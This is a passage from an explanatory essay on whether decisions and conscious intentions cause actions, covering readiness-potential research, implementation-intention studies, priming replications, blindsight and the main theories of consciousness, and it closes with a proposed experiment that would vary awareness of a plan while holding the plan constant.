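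If the brain accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, a signal that tracks this process should rise faster before quick responses than before slow ones, and it should reach about the same level just before every response. Fong and colleagues found this pattern before both free and forced choices in a signal over the back of the head called the centro-parietal positivity. Rhythmic activity over the motor cortex behaved in a broadly similar way. A slow shift over the left motor cortex also reached a consistent level, but it was less clear that it rose faster before quick responses. They found no typical RP at the top of the head. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced choices took 0.86, but none of the signals differed reliably between the two kinds of choice just before the key press.

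These results suggest that the brain may use a similar process whether people are choosing a colour they like or only identifying the one in front of them. Fong and Feuerriegel's explanation, in *Doughnuts and decision making*, is that the evidence in a free choice comes from the person's own preferences, goals and experiences. If so, deliberate and arbitrary choices might also differ only in the evidence the brain accumulates, which would not require the two separate mechanisms that Maoz and colleagues proposed. However, Fong and colleagues did not compare deliberate choices with arbitrary ones, and choosing the colour of an imaginary balloon has few consequences. Failing to find a difference also does not prove that the signals were the same.

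Fong and Feuerriegel also write that a choice "happens a little faster than you realise". Their experiment did not show this, because people pressed a key when they had decided but did not report when they became aware of deciding. The signals show how activity builds up before the key press, and a conscious process could have contributed to it.

### A brain without a separate decision step

*A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions* (Nield, September 2026) reported on a theoretical article by Tom James of Indiana University that involved no experiments or brain scans. An earlier version, *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), criticises the idea that the brain senses, then decides, then acts. James argues that sensory and motor processes continuously affect one another and together select an action, with no separate decision step between them.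 His argument covers simple choices, not those that need lengthy reasoning.

Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain* gives the example of a robot that follows walls. Its designers gave it only simple circuits that connect sensing to movement, yet it seems to have a strategy. Behaviour can therefore look like the result of a decision when no part of the system makes one. The example does not show that human brains work this way, because we know the robot's circuits but are still trying to find out how brains work.

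Some neuroscientists have reached a related view. Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *No Central Executive?*, describe recent findings that decisions about what people or animals perceive emerge from many brain areas influencing one another, without a strict sequence. But a process can involve many areas and still be a decision, just as a committee can decide without a chairman. The centro-parietal positivity is also some evidence that deciding is a distinct stage from preparing a movement, although its meaning outside perceptual tasks is still disputed.

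Tom James also makes the stronger claim that decisions never cause actions. He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity, which we can change only by moving parts of the object. When someone steps on something sharp, neural activity causes both the pain and the scream, so an anaesthetic that blocks the activity prevents both. He thinks neural activity likewise causes both decisions and actions, which makes decisions seem to cause actions.

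Tom James calls this view physicalism, but his argument treats decisions as non-physical. Most physicalists would say that a decision either is a pattern of neural activity or exists because of one, and can therefore cause a movement. The centre of gravity is not a clear example of something without effects. A lorry may tip over on a bend because its centre of gravity is too high, even though the only way to lower it is to move the cargo. The anaesthetic example does not support one view over the other, because people would stop screaming whether the pain caused the screaming or only accompanied it.

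His claim that decisions cause nothing does not depend on when people become aware of them. But if the brain has no separate decision step, it becomes harder to say that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding. There may be no single moment of decision, either at the start of the RP or at the crossing of a threshold, to compare with W. Jeay-Bizot (2026) concludes in *From intention to action* that researchers have yet to show that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them, and recommends looking for activity that predicts which option a person will choose.

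Researchers can still ask whether people become aware of an intention while they can stop the movement. They can estimate the point of no return by interrupting movements at different times, without first identifying when the brain decided. If awareness regularly came after that point, it would be too late to affect whether the movement began, even if no single brain event counted as the decision.

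## Whether conscious plans and awareness change behaviour, 1999 to 2026

Participants in a Libet-style experiment agree to move a hand well before any readiness potential (RP) begins, so several critics conclude that timing studies test for the effects of consciousness too late. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* treats the agreement as the voluntary decision and the later movements as rather automatic.

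Pacherie adds that a distal intention continues to guide action after a proximal intention has formed. Someone walking to the post office also intends to cross each road on the way, but still turns left at the church because of the earlier decision to go to the post office.

However, nobody has timed when participants became aware of agreeing, and their brains might have settled that decision before they were aware of it, too. Nahmias argues more cautiously that Wegner has not shown that conscious will plays no role in planning. To show that it does, researchers need to change people's conscious plans and see whether their behaviour changes.

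### Deciding when and where

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I intend to exercise more", from an implementation intention, which is an if-then plan such as "If I finish work before six, I will go to the pool". He theorises that such a plan links a situation to an action, so that the situation later triggers the action much as it would trigger a habit. The plan takes only one mental act to form, rather than the many repetitions a habit needs.

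Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, tested the idea on 86 students in Munich. A week before Christmas, they asked the students to write a report on their Christmas Eve within the two days after it, which are public holidays in Germany. A randomly chosen half also decided when and where they would start, such as after church at their father's desk. They wrote this down, pictured the situation and silently told themselves that they would write the report then. All the students took away a form and a stamped envelope, and a code on each anonymous report let the researchers match it to a group.

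The researchers received 39 reports and could match 36 of them. Twelve of the 17 planners who sent a report (71 per cent) had written it during the holidays, compared with 6 of the 19 other students (32 per cent). Ten of those 12 planners wrote on the day they had chosen. The planners' envelopes were also postmarked nearly eight days earlier on average, so the planners probably had not just written false dates on their reports. Their reports were shorter (183 words on average, against 258), so planning does not seem to have made them keener on the task.

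These percentages leave out the students who sent nothing. If each group contained 43 students, 28 per cent of the planners and 14 per cent of the others sent an identifiable report that they had written on time. That is still twice as many, but with so few students the difference is not statistically significant.

Later studies support the idea much more strongly. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 independent tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. This means that the averages for people with and without a plan differed by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically vary). If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) note that more than 8,000 people took part, and that the plans helped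 beyond having the goal alone.

The latest meta-analysis, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), covers 642 tests. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across different kinds of thought, feeling and behaviour. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were strongly motivated.

Gollwitzer is an author of both meta-analyses. Some large trials outside the laboratory have found smaller effects. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported that prompting employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination raised the vaccination rate by about four percentage points. In 2018 Mariana Carrera and colleagues found that asking gym members to plan the days and times of their visits had almost no effect on how often they went. Such plans seem to change behaviour, but not always by much.

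### Mele's argument

Mele thinks that this research gives good evidence that conscious intentions cause actions. Mathieson, who argues along similar lines, describes a study of women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. All of those who formed an implementation intention reported doing so, compared with 53 per cent of those who had only the goal. The argument from such studies has three steps:

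1. People who form implementation intentions carry out their goals more often than similar people who do not.
2. The people in these studies were conscious of forming their intentions.
3. So conscious intentions, or the brain states that correspond to them, are among the causes of what people do.

In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) distinguishes the philosophers' doctrine from "scientific epiphenomenalism", the claim that neither conscious intentions nor their physical correlates help to cause the corresponding movements. He notes that scientists cannot separate a conscious intention from its physical correlates to test their effects separately. He therefore sets aside epiphenomenalism about experience and argues against the scientific version, which experiments can test.

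It works well against that claim, but it does not show that being aware of a plan matters. If patients who take a drug in a red capsule recover faster than patients who take nothing, we cannot tell whether the drug or the red dye helped them, because everyone who took one also took the other. Similarly, everyone in the planning studies who had a plan was also conscious of forming it. The intention might produce the action while whatever makes the intention conscious contributes nothing. Mele acknowledges a version of this problem in *Free Will and Science* and credits it to the philosopher Richard Holton.

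An epiphenomenalist might add that people would have acted the same way if they had formed the plan unconsciously. Mele replies that the conscious plan could still be a cause. If Sally's mother drives her to school, the drive causes her to arrive, even if her father would otherwise have driven her there by the same time. This is a fair reply to one argument for epiphenomenalism, but it does not show that awareness helps cause the action rather than merely accompanying it.

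Mathieson knows of no experiment in which unconsciously formed plans worked as well as conscious ones, and places the burden of proof on those who think they can. However, hardly anyone has tried to make people form detailed plans unconsciously, so the absence of such a result is only weak evidence that conscious plans work better.

Mathieson also concludes that intentions have more effect when they are access conscious, meaning available for reasoning, speech and action. But in that argument, an intention is access conscious if it has an enhanced role, such as being more likely to produce its usual effects, so access consciousness makes a difference by definition. The experiments show that people's plans can have this enhanced role, but not that the role depends on anything we would ordinarily call awareness.

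According to Gollwitzer's theory, once someone has made the plan, the situation triggers the action without any further conscious decision. If the theory is right, planning studies support a role for consciousness hours or days before an action, but are also consistent with Libet's view that the last step can be unconscious.

### Experiments on conscious thought

Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011), in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, reviewed experiments on much more than planning. These experiments randomly assigned people to different conscious thoughts and then measured their behaviour. They excluded studies of what people said they would do, and reluctantly accepted people's reports of what they had done.

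In one of these experiments, students who imagined studying hard for an exam got better grades, while students who imagined receiving a high grade did not. In another, golfers who pictured a successful putt improved, and those who pictured the ball just missing the hole got worse. People who imagined eating a lot of a certain sweet later ate less of it.

Baumeister and colleagues called the evidence that conscious thoughts cause behaviour "extensive" and "empirically strong", but they found little sign of direct control. In nearly all the studies, a gap separated the thought from the behaviour, and unconscious processes probably filled it. People often performed a well-practised movement worse when they tried to control it consciously. Musicians who counted backwards in sixes while improvising could still keep the beat and stay in key, but their melodies suffered. Baumeister and colleagues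 accepted that these findings are compatible with Libet's results.

The review appeared before psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale, and some of its examples now look doubtful. It cites a 2007 study in which people gave more to one named victim than to a cause described by statistics, unless they deliberated first. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated parts of that study in 2023 and did not find the preference for the named victim that deliberation had reportedly removed.

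Many of the experiments also compared two conscious thoughts. The golfers who pictured success and those who pictured failure were equally conscious of what they pictured, so their scores show that the *content* of a thought matters. To test whether being conscious matters, researchers have to compare a conscious thought with an unconscious one that has the same content. Baumeister and colleagues said their review provided little information about whether thoughts would have the same effects if they were unconscious.

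### Sight without awareness

Research on perception comes closer to that comparison. Blindsight patients can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see, but they usually have to be asked. Philosophers often give the example of a thirsty patient who does not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. If this is typical, awareness may be what lets people use information on their own initiative.

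In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues tested whether a blindsight patient known as G.Y. could use his correct guesses to win money. He said whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field, then placed a small or large bet on his answer. He was right about 70 per cent of the time, but chose the large bet on only about half of his correct answers. Apparently he could use information about the pattern to answer but not to decide how much to bet. He may also have bet low because he disliked losing money, even when he was fairly confident.

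Some patients do act without prompting. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man whose strokes had destroyed the main visual area on both sides of his brain. He was blind by every ordinary test, but he walked along a corridor without his stick and avoided the boxes and other objects in his way. Unconscious vision can therefore steer the body around obstacles, even if it seldom gives people a reason to start walking.

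Researchers disagree about whether blindsight is unconscious. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that patients have very poor conscious vision and are reluctant to describe it as seeing. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that caution about reporting does not explain all the results. Even if Michel and Lau are right, blindsight patients, like Huxley's frog, have lost brain tissue as well as awareness. Their remaining vision is much weaker than normal, and this alone might explain why they make so little use of it.

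### The limits of unconscious priming

Priming experiments study healthy people rather than people with brain damage, and influence them without their knowledge. Custers and Aarts (2010) used such experiments in *The Unconscious Will* to argue that people can pursue goals without being aware of them. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues showed people a picture of a pound coin or a penny, then had them squeeze a grip to win a share of the money. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture appeared too briefly for them to say which coin it was.

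Other famous results have not held up. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed walkers with infrared sensors in 2012 and found no slowing. In a second experiment, the students did walk more slowly when the experimenters expected them to. In 2018 a team from many laboratories tested 4,493 people to see whether they did better on trivia questions after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. The two groups' scores differed by 0.14 percentage points.

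The walkers had seen the words and the quiz-takers had thought about the professors, and researchers claimed only that neither group noticed the influence on their behaviour. Experiments with pictures or words that people cannot consciously see have a better record, but the effects are usually small and short-lived. In 1994 James Debner and Larry Jacoby flashed up a word, then gave people the beginning of a word and asked them to complete it with any word except the one they had just seen. People tended to use the flashed word anyway when it appeared very briefly, but could avoid it when it stayed longer. Awareness seems to have let them resist the response the word prompted, although a longer display also gives the brain more information.

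It is hard to prove that someone was unaware. Researchers often ask participants a few questions about what they saw and, if the answers are no better than chance, conclude that the participants saw nothing. But a short test on a small group can easily miss weak awareness. In 2016 Miguel Vadillo and colleagues pooled such tests from studies of supposedly unconscious visual learning. Most of the individual tests had found no awareness, but when the results were combined, participants scored above chance. Some "unconscious" effects may therefore come from participants who were partly aware.

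In *Maybe it helps to be conscious, after all*, Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo (2014) suggest studying how conscious and unconscious processes work together instead of arguing about which matters more. This is sensible, but researchers still need to find out what the conscious processes add.

### What theories of consciousness say it does

Scientists who study consciousness disagree about this because they disagree about what consciousness is. Three theories give quite different answers.

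According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including those for memory, speech and planning. A conscious plan therefore has more influence than an unconscious one, on this view, because more of the brain can use it. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a version based on networks of neurons. In 2001 Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argued that people need consciousness to hold information in mind, combine mental operations in new ways and start actions on their own initiative. As evidence, they cited patients with blindsight, who do not spontaneously act on things in the blind part of their visual field.

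On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person represents themselves as being in it. For example, an intention to post a letter is conscious if the person is suitably aware of having it, but it could guide them to the postbox without that awareness. David Rosenthal, a leading defender of these theories, concluded in 2008 that the consciousness of thoughts and desires has little or no useful function of its own. Others who favour the approach disagree. Lau thinks that a higher-order system helps the brain distinguish between signals from the world, imagination and noise, which would affect what people do.

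Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, in a way that we could not reproduce by treating the parts separately. The theory does not define consciousness by its effects on behaviour, so a network with feedback loops could be conscious while one that passed signals in only one direction would not be, even if the two behaved identically.

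Tononi denies that this amounts to epiphenomenalism. In 2022 he and his colleagues argued that a conscious system has causal power as a whole, and that when a person decides something, the conscious whole causes the action and the individual neurons do not. Critics can accept that the whole has effects and still ask what consciousness contributes to behaviour if an unconscious system could behave identically.

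Suppose a woman's plan to buy milk guides her all afternoon, although she could not tell anyone she has it. A higher-order theorist could say the plan is unconscious and works perfectly well. A workspace theorist would expect an unconscious plan to do less. For example, it might make her turn into the shop but not help her find another if that one is closed. An integrated information theorist would need to know about the physical connections in her brain, because her behaviour alone would not settle whether the plan was part of her experience.

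Supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory jointly tested some of their predictions and published the results in 2025. The researchers used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. They did not find the lasting synchronised activity at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, or the general burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when a picture disappeared. The experiment concerned which brain activity accompanies seeing, so neither result shows what conscious seeing enables people to do.

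### Separating a plan from awareness of it

An epiphenomenalist can accept every reliable result in this field. When researchers tell students to choose a time and place for writing a report, the instructions change the students' brains as well as their experiences. The change in the brain might produce both the experience of planning and the finished report. The same could be true in the studies of exams, golf and flu vaccinations. As with painkillers, whether these results show that the experience is a cause depends on whether experience is physical.

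Epiphenomenalism about conscious intention is easier to test because researchers might be able to change people's awareness of a plan without changing the plan.

Suppose that people are reading a long story on a screen and have to press a pedal whenever the word "harbour" appears. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Everyone forms the same plan in the same words: "If I see 'harbour', I will press the pedal."
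2. Shortly before the word appears, half of the participants, chosen at random, do something that drives the plan out of their minds.
3. On some trials, the researchers interrupt people at this point and ask what they are thinking about, to check that the two groups differ in awareness.
4. On other trials, they measure the strength of the plan without mentioning it, by timing how quickly people recognise the word "harbour". In 1993 Thomas Goschke and Julius Kuhl found that people recognise words from a task they intend to do faster than words from a task they only have to remember.
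5. On the remaining trials the word appears in the story, and the researchers count how often people press the pedal.

If the plan was equally strong in both groups but the aware group pressed more often, awareness of the plan, or the brain activity specific to that awareness, probably helped. If both groups pressed equally often, that would be evidence for epiphenomenalism about conscious intention, at least for simple plans. The second step is the hard part because whatever distracts people from the plan may also make them slower to notice the word. The researchers would need a separate test to rule this out. Recognition speed might also measure only part of a plan's strength.

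Existing studies have done parts of this. Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment by Esther Papies and others that compared if-then plans with training that strengthened the same link between a cue and an action. Both worked at first, but after a week the plans worked better. This suggests that a plan is more than a trained association, but people with a plan also understood what they were supposed to do and why, so awareness was not the only difference. In 2009 Ute Bayer and colleagues found that if-then plans could speed up people's responses even when the cue appeared too briefly for them to see it. The participants were still aware of their plans.

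No published study seems to have matched the strength of people's plans while varying their awareness of them, but in 2015 Ai Koizumi and colleagues did something similar with vision. They designed pairs of images that people could identify equally accurately but with different degrees of confidence, then used the images as signals to respond, hold back or prepare for a different task. Greater confidence made little difference to how well people did this. Confidence about an image is not the same as awareness of an intention, and people may have been conscious of the images at both levels of confidence, but the experiment shows how researchers could keep performance equal while changing what people think they know.
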